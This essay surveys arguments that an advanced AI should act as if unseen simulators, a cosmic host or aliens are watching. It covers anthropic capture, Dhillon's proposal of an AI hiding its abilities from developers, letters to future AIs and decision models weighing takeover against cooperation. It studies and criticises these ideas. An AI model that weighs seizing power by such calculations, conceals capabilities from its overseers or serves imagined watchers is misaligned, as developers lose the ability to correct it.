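We seem to be living just as humanity builds its first very capable AIs, and this may be because simulators are especially interested in this period. They might want to know how the transition went, or how it could have gone on other worlds.

Bostrom considers a similar thought for exceptionally influential people. Suppose simulators run ten simulations of the whole population and 1,000 others that use less computing power, in which only 100 key figures are detailed enough to be conscious. An ordinary person then has ten simulated counterparts for each real one and should be 91% confident of being simulated. A key figure has 1,010 and should be 99.9% confident. The first AI of its kind could well be a key figure. But an unsimulated world would have key figures too, so the inference depends entirely on a guess about what interests simulators.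 Bostrom calls the theory behind such reasoning murky.

Can our apparent position in history tell us whether humanity will end soon or whether we are in a simulation of the turning point? Suppose 10 billion people live at the turning point in the original history. In the third hypothesis below, their descendants run 1,000 simulations of that period, each containing another 10 billion people. The priors are invented for illustration.

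| Hypothesis | Prior | People who seem to live at the turning point | All people | Credence under SSA | Credence under SIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity ends soon | 10% | 10 billion | 200 billion | 51.0% | 0.1% |
| Long future, no simulations | 80% | 10 billion | 200 trillion | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| Long future, 1,000 simulations | 10% | 10.01 trillion | 210 trillion | 48.6% | 99.1% |

Under SSA with everyone in the reference class, the share of people who seem to live at the turning point is 5% if humanity ends soon and 4.8% if the simulations exist. Seeming to live at the turning point is strong evidence against a long future without simulations, but it barely distinguishes between the other two hypotheses. Under SIA, the simulation hypothesis becomes by far the most probable, because the simulations contain about a thousand times as many people in our apparent position. If the reference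 class contains only people who seem to live at the turning point, SSA leaves all three priors unchanged.

Waiting might not settle the question either. Simulators interested only in the turning point would have no reason to continue afterwards. Bostrom adds that simulating even one posthuman civilisation might take too much computing power. If so, we should expect our simulation to stop when we are about to become posthuman. To people inside the simulation, that could look just like an early end to humanity.

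Evidence about dangers and technology is more useful. If we discovered a hazard that almost no advanced civilisation survives, an early end would become more likely and simulations less likely. If humanity came close to technological maturity with no serious danger in sight, the reverse would hold.

Humans also seem to have appeared early in the history of the universe, which Hanson and colleagues use as their main evidence for expanding civilisations. Bostrom discusses an analogue of his simulation argument in which advanced civilisations seed planets with life, and notes that an early date limits how many planets they could have seeded by now. An early date does not limit the number of simulations, because the apparent age of a simulated universe is itself simulated.

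### Anthropic capture

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) describes how the simulation argument might restrain an AI, an effect he calls "anthropic capture". According to the summary in Habdank's *A testable framework for AI alignment* (2026), an AI with modest, easily satisfied goals may think it quite likely that it is in a simulation, and so behave in ways it expects its simulators to reward. The simulators need not exist for this to work, since only the AI's credence in them affects its behaviour.

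Let s be the AI's credence that it is in a simulation whose operators will give it what it wants if it cooperates with humans, and nothing if it seizes power. Suppose that otherwise it would be certain to reach its goal by seizing power and 99% likely to reach it by cooperating. The chance of success is then:

P(success if it cooperates) = s + 0.99 × (1 − s)

P(success if it seizes power) = 1 − s

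Cooperation is better whenever s is above about 1%. The threshold is this low only because the AI's goal is modest. If the AI wanted as much of something as possible, and seizing power in the real world would bring it a million times more than cooperation, s would have to exceed 99.9999%.

A credence of 1% may still be hard to reach, because three claims must all be true: the AI is in a simulation, the simulators observe what it does, and they reward cooperation with humans. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) adds that an AI might gradually lose this belief if it never saw the simulators intervene. For example, if they had a 10% chance of intervening visibly each year, ten years without an intervention would cut the odds that they exist to about a third of what they were. But those years would not be evidence against simulators who waited until the end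 to give out rewards, because such simulators would never intervene visibly.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) uses the same term for an AI whose task is to predict its data. If the AI treats its data as possibly coming from a simulation, it may predict that the simulators will suddenly change the world. A hostile future superintelligence could exploit this by running many simulations of the predictor, deliberately raising the fraction of its instances that are simulated, in order to influence its output. One hope is that the predictor would never devote capacity to the idea of being simulated, since it can do well in training without it.

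### Whether the simulators would be looking

In *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, Bostrom calls simulators "omniscient" in the sense that they can monitor everything that happens. Whether they would do so depends on why they run the simulation. *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks* (2019) lists entertainment among the possible motives, which would require an audience, but notes that most people's lives are probably too boring to attract one. Another motive is "measure manipulation", in which a future AI simulates many happy observers so that most observers who ever exist are happy. This would work even if nobody watched them. Researchers who wanted to know how often civilisations fail might record the outcomes and ignore the individuals.

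Habdank proposes giving AIs a worldview in which simulators use human lives as training data and monitor every part of the simulation. He chose these features to encourage good behaviour and offers them as a hypothesis to test, so the proposal is not evidence that simulators watch. He also cites Robin Hanson, who argued instead that people who might be simulated should, other things being equal, try to be entertaining and care less about others. What simulators would reward depends on their purpose, which we don't know.

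The need to save computing power is a more general reason to expect to be watched. The simulation Bostrom describes saves computing power by filling in microscopic detail only when someone is about to look at it, so something has to track what everyone believes and is about to do. Bostrom expects superintelligent AI to do this tracking. Such an AI would be a watcher, but it might respond only to threats to the illusion. A simulation that computed everything in full would not need this kind of watcher.

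Even simulators who care about our conduct may not act on it. *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (Bostrom, 2024) suggests that a simulation's purpose could require them not to interfere. They might have a stronger reason to react if we found out about them. The philosopher Preston Greene has argued that if simulated people found empirical proof that they were simulated, their history would no longer resemble an unsimulated one, and the simulators might shut the simulation down. Bostrom agrees that we should probably not run an experiment that could provide such proof. An AI able to search physics for flaws might be more likely than humans to trigger a shutdown. Purely philosophical arguments are safer, because people in unsimulated worlds would think of them too.

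### The copy outside the simulation

An AI that is nearly certain it is simulated may still have reason to act as if it were not. Suppose there is one AI in the original universe and 1,000 simulated copies of it, and all of them will make the same choice because they reason the same way. The choice affects 10^20 future lives in the original universe and 10 billion in each simulation, or 10^13 across all the simulations. It therefore affects ten million times as many lives in the original universe, even though only one of the 1,001 AIs is there.

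This comparison assumes that the AI cares equally about everyone its choice affects. If it cared only about what happened to itself, each copy would count the same, and the simulations together would matter 1,000 times as much as the original. The simulations also matter more if the original civilisation is likely to fail whatever the AI does. The same is true if the simulators act on what they observe, because a simulated AI's choice could then have effects far beyond its own world.

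## From the chance of being watched to how an AI should act

Whether an AI should act as if someone is watching depends on how likely it thinks that is, how much effort the precaution takes, and how much harm it could prevent. People lock their doors without believing that there is a burglar outside, because locking a door takes little effort and a burglary can do a lot of harm. Several authors argue that an advanced AI should take similar precautions against unseen observers, but they disagree about who these observers might be and what would satisfy them.

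### Bostrom's cosmic host

The most general of these arguments comes from Bostrom, who uses the term "cosmic host" for the entity or entities whose preferences dominate at the largest scale. In outline, it goes:

1. There is probably a cosmic host.
2. Its members may share norms about how civilisations and their AIs should behave.
3. Some members may be able to affect things we care about, depending on whether we follow these norms.
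4. We may also have moral reasons to respect the norms.

He concludes that we should approach the host with humility, and that any superintelligence we build should be a "good cosmic citizen", meaning that it respects the host's norms and cooperates with its members.

Bostrom gives several reasons to accept the first premise. If we live in a simulation, someone is running it. If the universe is infinite or extremely large, it probably contains very advanced civilisations somewhere, and some theories of physics add other universes where they could exist. The gods of many religions would qualify as hosts, and so might a superintelligence that humans build later. SIA makes a host even more probable.

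These routes make a host much more probable than a watcher, since most of the host's members could be too far away ever to see Earth. Bostrom answers that the host may not need to see us. A distant civilisation could predict how civilisations like ours behave and let the prediction influence what it does in its own region. If we care about what happens there, we have a reason to behave as it would like. But this reason applies only if the civilisation can predict us accurately, and an AI that considered only the physical effects of its own actions would ignore it.

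The moral reasons do not depend on the host's ability to reward or punish us. Bostrom compares us to a passenger in a sleeping compartment where everyone else has asked to keep the window open. The passenger may have a moral reason to leave it open even if they are strong enough to close it. Members of the host may also understand morality better than we do, since they would know more than we do about almost everything else.

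*What can we say about the cosmic host*, a reply from 2026, points out that the argument needs five claims, each depending on the ones before it. Advanced civilisations must be rational in some recognisable sense, and some of them must be able to coordinate over vast distances. They must have stable preferences about the universe at large, those preferences must give us reasons to act, and a superintelligence must be able to discover them. If each claim were 70% likely given the earlier ones, the chance that all five hold would be only about 17%.

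The reply also distinguishes norms from domination. A norm persists because many parties expect each other to follow it. If a rule holds only because a stronger party can easily impose it, we may have a prudential reason to obey, but we have much less moral reason to. Humility is also hard to practice when nobody knows what the norms are.

*God, the Cosmic Host, and AI Creation* (2024), a religious response to Bostrom, goes further than he does and argues that we can't coherently trust in a superhuman future for humanity while doubting that superhuman intelligence already exists. But some civilization has to be the first to develop superhuman intelligence, so a person who thinks humanity may be alone in the observable universe can consistently expect it to have a superhuman future.

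### Staying close to humanity

Dhillon (2025), in *A Silent Universe and the Future of AGI*, starts from the dark forest hypothesis and writes partly in the voice of a future AI. His argument has three premises:

1. An AI with almost any goal has a reason to survive, since it can't pursue the goal otherwise.
2. Older civilisations may destroy newcomers that look threatening, and an AI can never be certain that there are none.
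3. An AI that visibly broke away from humanity would look more threatening than one whose growth seemed to be part of ordinary human progress, because biological life is slow to multiply and hard to move between stars.

Dhillon concludes that an AI seeking to survive should tie its growth to humanity's, which would give it a reason to keep humanity flourishing whether or not it cared about people. He presents this as a thought experiment for the worst case, not as a forecast.

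The third premise is the weakest. Hunters who attack any technology would attack ours too, so staying close to humans would not protect the AI from them. It would help only against watchers who tolerate human technology but not independent AIs, and who cannot tell the two apart. Watchers with probes in the solar system could probably tell them apart, and watchers 1,000 light-years away have not yet seen either.

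The strategy would also be dangerous for people. An AI that hid its abilities from distant watchers would also have to hide them from its developers, who would then find it harder to notice and correct mistakes. Dhillon acknowledges that people would unknowingly serve as cover, and that the AI might steer them away from projects that attracted attention. People would be safe only while the AI believed that it needed cover and that they were the best available.

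### Warnings sent to the stars

*Warning Aliens About the Dangerous AI We Might Create* proposes using radio transmitters to tell possible listeners that Earth may soon produce a hostile AI. The main purpose is to influence the AI. The reasoning is:

1. A misaligned AI deciding whether to seize control of Earth will weigh the risk of failure against what it could gain.
2. It could gain less if other civilisations were prepared to resist it.
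3. It could not quickly find out whether anyone had received a warning.

Sending a warning should therefore make a takeover slightly less attractive. Suppose cooperating with humans is worth 50 units to the AI and a successful takeover is worth 100. The AI should attempt a takeover if its chance of success is above 50%. If the warning reduces the value of success to 90, the chance has to be above about 56%.

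The post argues that such an AI could spread fastest by radio, sending instructions that would lead any receiver who followed them to build a copy of it. Aliens who had been warned would ignore the instructions, so the AI would have to send ships. A ship travelling to the Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light-years away, at 90% of the speed of light would arrive about 280,000 years after the warning, giving any civilisation there time to prepare. The AI would also have to wait 5 million years for a reply from Andromeda before it could conclude from the silence that nobody there had heard.

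Critics in the comments doubt that a warning would help anyone. One points out that a civilisation may spend only a couple of centuries between inventing radio and becoming too advanced to need the advice. Another asks whether we could send a readable message even to a twin of our civilisation at the nearest star. A third expects that a warning would not slow the AI and might make it hurry. The post's defender replies that success is extremely unlikely, but the possible benefit is enormous and a broadcast is cheap.

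That reply concerns the benefit to aliens. The effect on the AI depends on how much the broadcast changes its beliefs, which is probably very little. The AI would know before any broadcast that others might exist. It could use the transmitter's power to calculate how far away the signal was readable, and could see that any aliens already watching us in secret didn't need a warning.

### Letters to a future AI

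Some authors address the AI directly. Turchin (2021), in *Message to Any Future AI*, writes to a "paperclip maximizer", a hypothetical AI that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. He collects about 40 arguments for sparing humanity, many of which share this form:

1. The AI can't be sure that nobody will judge it by how it treats humans. It may be in a simulation built to test this, or it may later meet aliens who care.
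2. Treating humanity well would cost it about one-millionth of its resources.
3. Killing humanity is irreversible, whereas an AI that spares us can change its mind later.

Turchin concludes that the AI would make more paperclips by treating us well. One-millionth of a galaxy's resources would give humanity the energy of about 100,000 stars. He regards the letter as a last defence, for use only if every better method of making AI safe has failed, and estimates that publishing it raises humanity's chance of survival by roughly 1%.

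In 2007, Rolf Nelson proposed an unusual variant of the simulation argument for sparing us. He promised that if humanity built a friendly AI, that AI would simulate the hostile ones that might have existed instead and switch off any that destroyed humanity. A real hostile AI would then have to consider that it might be one of these simulations. Nelson specifies both who is watching and what the watcher wants, which most of the other arguments do not. However, as Turchin says, the hostile AI may doubt that anyone will ever build the friendly one.

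Turchin also presents his letter as a clue that the AI is in a simulation, because the simulators might have put the idea into his head. But it is almost no evidence of that, since a person worried about AI could easily write such a letter in an unsimulated world. An AI would also know that people wrote the letter to protect themselves and would have done so whether or not its arguments were sound.

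The number of arguments matters less than it may seem, because most of Turchin's arguments about watchers assume that someone will observe the AI and reward kindness to humans. If that assumption is false, all the arguments that depend on it fail. If 40 arguments each had a 0.1% chance of being right, there would be a 3.9% chance that at least one was right, but this calculation requires the arguments to be independent.

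*Epistle to the Successor* (2025) revises an earlier letter of this kind. It asks which arguments for kindness would make sense to an AI whose concepts and values differ radically from ours. A commenter on *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence* raises the more serious worry that these letters may replace a risk of extinction with a risk of suffering. An AI that kept humans alive only in case someone was watching would have little reason to make their lives worth living, unless it thought the watchers could tell the difference and cared.

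### When restraint pays

A simple model brings these arguments together. An AI can either expand freely or restrain itself. Let p be the chance that watchers will punish it for expanding and r the chance that they will punish it for restraint. L is how much a punishment would cost it, as a fraction of everything it could otherwise achieve, and C is what restraint costs even if nobody is watching. A reward it misses counts as a punishment. The expected results are:

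value of expanding = 1 − p × L

value of restraint = 1 − C − r × L

Restraint is therefore the better choice if:

(p − r) × L > C

Suppose that p is 1%, r is 0.1% and the AI would lose everything if punished, so L is 1. The left side is 0.9%. If the AI would lose 0.5% through restraint, restraint is the better choice, even though the AI is 98.9% confident that nobody will punish it for either choice. The table shows what happens when r and C change, with p still at 1% and L at 1.

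| r | C | (p − r) × L | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.9% | Restraint |
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% | Equal |
| 0.8% | 0.5% | 0.2% | Expansion |
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 0.9% | Equal |
| 0.1% | 5% | 0.9% | Expansion |
| 0.1% | 0.0001% | 0.9% | Restraint |
| 1% | 0.0001% | 0% | Expansion |

The last two rows use Turchin's figure of one-millionth for what an AI loses by showing restraint. With a loss that small, almost any net chance of punishment is enough to justify restraint, but restraint still isn't worthwhile if watchers are as likely to punish it as to punish the lack of it.

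A p of 1% may be too high. The invented figures for the three steps from existence to response gave a credence of only 0.1% in a responsive watcher, and p can't exceed that. Restraint that loses 0.5% would then be a mistake even if r were zero.

How much an AI loses by acting as if it is watched also depends on what it refrains from doing. An AI that wants as much of something as possible loses very little by sparing humanity, because it can still take the rest of the galaxy, but it loses nearly everything by staying on Earth. The arguments therefore give such an AI a much stronger reason to spare us than to stay on Earth. But watchers worried about rivals might not care whether an expanding AI had spared its makers.

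An AI with modest goals gives up less by staying small, which is why anthropic capture works best on it. Bostrom says that human values are modest in this way, since we would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1% chance of a hundred.

### A possibility is not a probability

*Simulation-Aware Fermi Prior* argues that because light travels at a finite speed, a supervising intelligence could always be somewhere the AI has not yet been able to observe. The AI can therefore never rule out being observed, and must always act as if it might be. Dhillon similarly writes that even a superintelligence a million years from now could not be certain it was alone, so it would still act with restraint.

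The premise is true, but it shows only that p is greater than zero. If p is one in a billion, restraint is worthwhile only if the AI gives up less than one-billionth of what it could achieve. An AI also can't rule out watchers who punish the use of prime numbers, but it would be foolish to stop using them for that reason. Dhillon treats permanent uncertainty as a strength because no amount of intelligence could remove it, but an AI can relax its caution without certainty if (p − r) × L is below C.

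The *Simulation-Aware Fermi Prior* post also takes the silent sky as evidence that expansion is a losing strategy. It assumes that many civilisations must have built superintelligences before us, and infers that something stopped them from spreading. But if intelligence is rare enough, the sky is silent because nobody tried to expand.

Making the punishment much worse does not solve the problem. Suppose L is a million, perhaps because the punishment would last an extremely long time. With C at 0.5%, restraint is now worthwhile if p exceeds r by more than five in a billion. But if r exceeds p by that much, restraint does as much harm as it was meant to prevent. Nobody can estimate two such probabilities accurately enough to know which is larger, so the AI couldn't tell whether restraint would help or hurt.

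### Watchers who want the opposite

Pascal's wager is the argument that we should believe in God in case he exists. The usual objection is that a different god might punish belief. An AI's possible watchers may also have conflicting wishes. Simulators who want to study unrestrained AIs might lose interest in one that behaved cautiously. Bostrom suggests that the cosmic host may want us to build superintelligence, and may dislike delays that increase the chance that we never do. A young AI that showed restraint by refusing to help build more capable systems could then be doing what the host least wants.

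The host's view of human interests is just as unclear. Bostrom considers a host made up mostly of AIs that escaped their makers' control. If AIs that escape usually end up with the same goal, the host might prefer that ours escape too, because it would then share that goal. If they instead compete with one another and all want unlimited resources, the host might prefer that we keep ours under control.

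Turchin replies that the reasons for and against killing humanity don't cancel, because an AI that spares us can still kill us later. Waiting does preserve options, so the AI gives up less by waiting than by acting. But that doesn't affect whether watchers would rather see the AI wait or act, and the AI can also lose options by waiting if humans use the time to build a rival AI or switch this one off.

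The silent sky gives some reason to think that p is greater than r for watchers within our galaxy. If they had been present for millions of years and wanted young civilisations to expand, we would probably see the results. The silence is more likely if they forbid expansion. This argument doesn't apply to simulators, who could show us an empty sky whatever they wanted us to do, or to distant members of the cosmic host. It also leaves p small, since an empty galaxy would explain the silence just as well.

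### Looking before expanding

An AI could put off choosing between restraint and expansion while it looks for watchers. If it lost one ten-billionth of everything it could reach for each year of delay, it would lose only one part in 100 million by waiting a century. With a loss that small, waiting is worthwhile even if p is barely greater than r. An AI that expected humans to shut it down, or a rival to overtake it, would stand to lose much more by waiting.

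But the search might reassure the AI enough to end its restraint. Suppose that all the watchers it worries about have probes in the solar system, and that a thorough search would find them 90% of the time. If the search finds nothing, p falls from 1% to about 0.1% and r from 0.1% to about 0.01%. The difference is then 0.09%, which is less than the 0.5% that restraint sacrifices, so restraint is no longer worthwhile. *Simulation-Aware Fermi Prior* leaves open whether a superintelligence would discard its caution once evidence against observation accumulated, but on this model it should.

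A failed search would not affect the AI's credence in simulators who never reveal themselves. Searching could also be risky, since a watcher might take a fleet of probes for the start of an expansion. And if people relied on this kind of restraint, their safety would depend on the AI never becoming good enough at astronomy to stop worrying about being watched.

### Keeping distant minds out of an AI's reasoning

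Some AI safety researchers take almost the opposite approach to the letter writers. They suggest that, until we are extremely confident in an AI's values and robustness, we should build it not to think about distant civilisations or simulators at all.

To predict a hostile superintelligence, an AI might have to run something very like one, which could then try to take control. The AI might become convinced that it was in a simulation and start serving its imagined simulators. It might give in to a threat that no distant mind had made, only because it expected one to. And if it modelled alien people in enough detail, the models might be able to suffer. Avoiding the subject seems simplest, since nobody urgently needs an AI to model distant civilisations, but a capable AI would naturally come across it, for example when trying to answer Fermi's question.

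Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, is not worried about a simulated superintelligence escaping from inside an AI. He also thinks safety researchers should meet a higher standard of proof before raising concerns that other AI researchers will dismiss as crazy, because otherwise nobody will listen to well-founded concerns that sound crazy. Eliezer Yudkowsky, another AI safety researcher, replies that the danger arises when a very powerful AI is designed to use only a fraction of its intellectual power. Such an AI might contain a smaller, hostile mind without that limit. He agrees that this would not be high on his list of dangers to explain to sceptics.

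Turchin recognises the second danger, warning that an AI persuaded that it is in a simulation may lose its alignment with its real creators and serve imaginary ones, whose goals may not be good. This is a strong objection to his own method, because developers can no longer correct an AI by telling it what they want once it cares more about what unseen observers want.

*What can we say about the cosmic host* reports early experiments relevant to this question. Language models played delegates with different philosophies and amended a short set of principles for an AI. Another model combined the amendments into two constitutions, one assuming 10% credence in a cosmic host and the other 90%. The 90% constitution gave human welfare much less weight. Several language models then received both constitutions, along with 30 moral dilemmas in which human welfare, the reduction of suffering and the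 host's supposed wishes pointed to different answers.

Claude Opus 4.5 strongly favoured human welfare, while GPT-5.1 generally prioritised reducing suffering. Gemini 3 Pro was the easiest to influence, and sided with the host more often under the constitution with 90% credence. The author warns that the results may partly reflect how models reason about long moral stories. They show that instructions to respect a cosmic host can compete with concern for people, but not how a superintelligence would behave.

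### Choosing without a credence

In the decision model, p depends on the AI's credence in watchers, and SSA and SIA can give very different values for that credence. Anthropic decision theory, which Stuart Armstrong proposed in 2011, lets the AI choose an action without first deciding between SSA and SIA. The AI gives each possible world its ordinary probability, with no adjustment for its own existence. It then works out which other agents will make the same choice because they reason the same way, and picks the option with the best expected result, by its own values, if they all chose it.

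Suppose there is a 99.9% chance that the galaxy produces only one AI like this and has no watchers, and a 0.1% chance that it produces 1,000 such AIs and has watchers who destroy any that expand. All the AIs reason alike. Each achieves 1 unit of what it wants if it expands unpunished, 0.995 if it restrains itself, and 0 if the watchers destroy it.

| Method | Credence in the crowded galaxy | Value of expanding | Value of restraint |
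|---|---|---|---|
| SSA, counting AIs in this position | 0.1% | 0.999 | 0.995 |
| SIA | 50% | 0.500 | 0.995 |
| Anthropic decision theory, average result per AI | not needed | 0.999 | 0.995 |
| Anthropic decision theory, total of all results | not needed | 0.999 | 1.989 |

Whether an AI should expand or choose restraint depends on its values rather than its credences. An AI that wants the best average result should expand, as it would under SSA. One that wants the highest total, such as a paperclip maximizer that values paperclips wherever they are, should choose restraint, as it would under SIA.

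Credences alone do not determine how an AI should act. An AI could accept SSA's 0.1% and still choose restraint if it treated the results for all 1,000 AIs as consequences of its own choice. An AI that cared only about itself, but did not know which of the AIs it was, would also need a rule for what counts as "itself".

Bostrom describes a case in which a large change in our credence that we are simulated might make no practical difference. Suppose a fair quantum coin toss determines whether a simulator arises who runs a vast number of simulations. If only one outcome happens and we reject SIA, the chance that we are simulated is about 50%. On the many-worlds interpretation, both outcomes happen in different branches and nearly all observers are simulated, so our credence should be close to 100%. But if we weight each branch by its probability, the expected number of simulated copies of us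 is the same in both cases. Someone who judges actions by their total effects may therefore have no reason to act differently.

Anthropic decision theory still requires ordinary probabilities for the possible worlds, and an AI has no reliable way to estimate the 0.1% probability in the example. The theory also provides no information about what watchers want. If the watchers in the crowded galaxy destroyed AIs that stayed at home instead of those that expanded, the same calculation of totals would favour expansion by 1.999 to 0.994.
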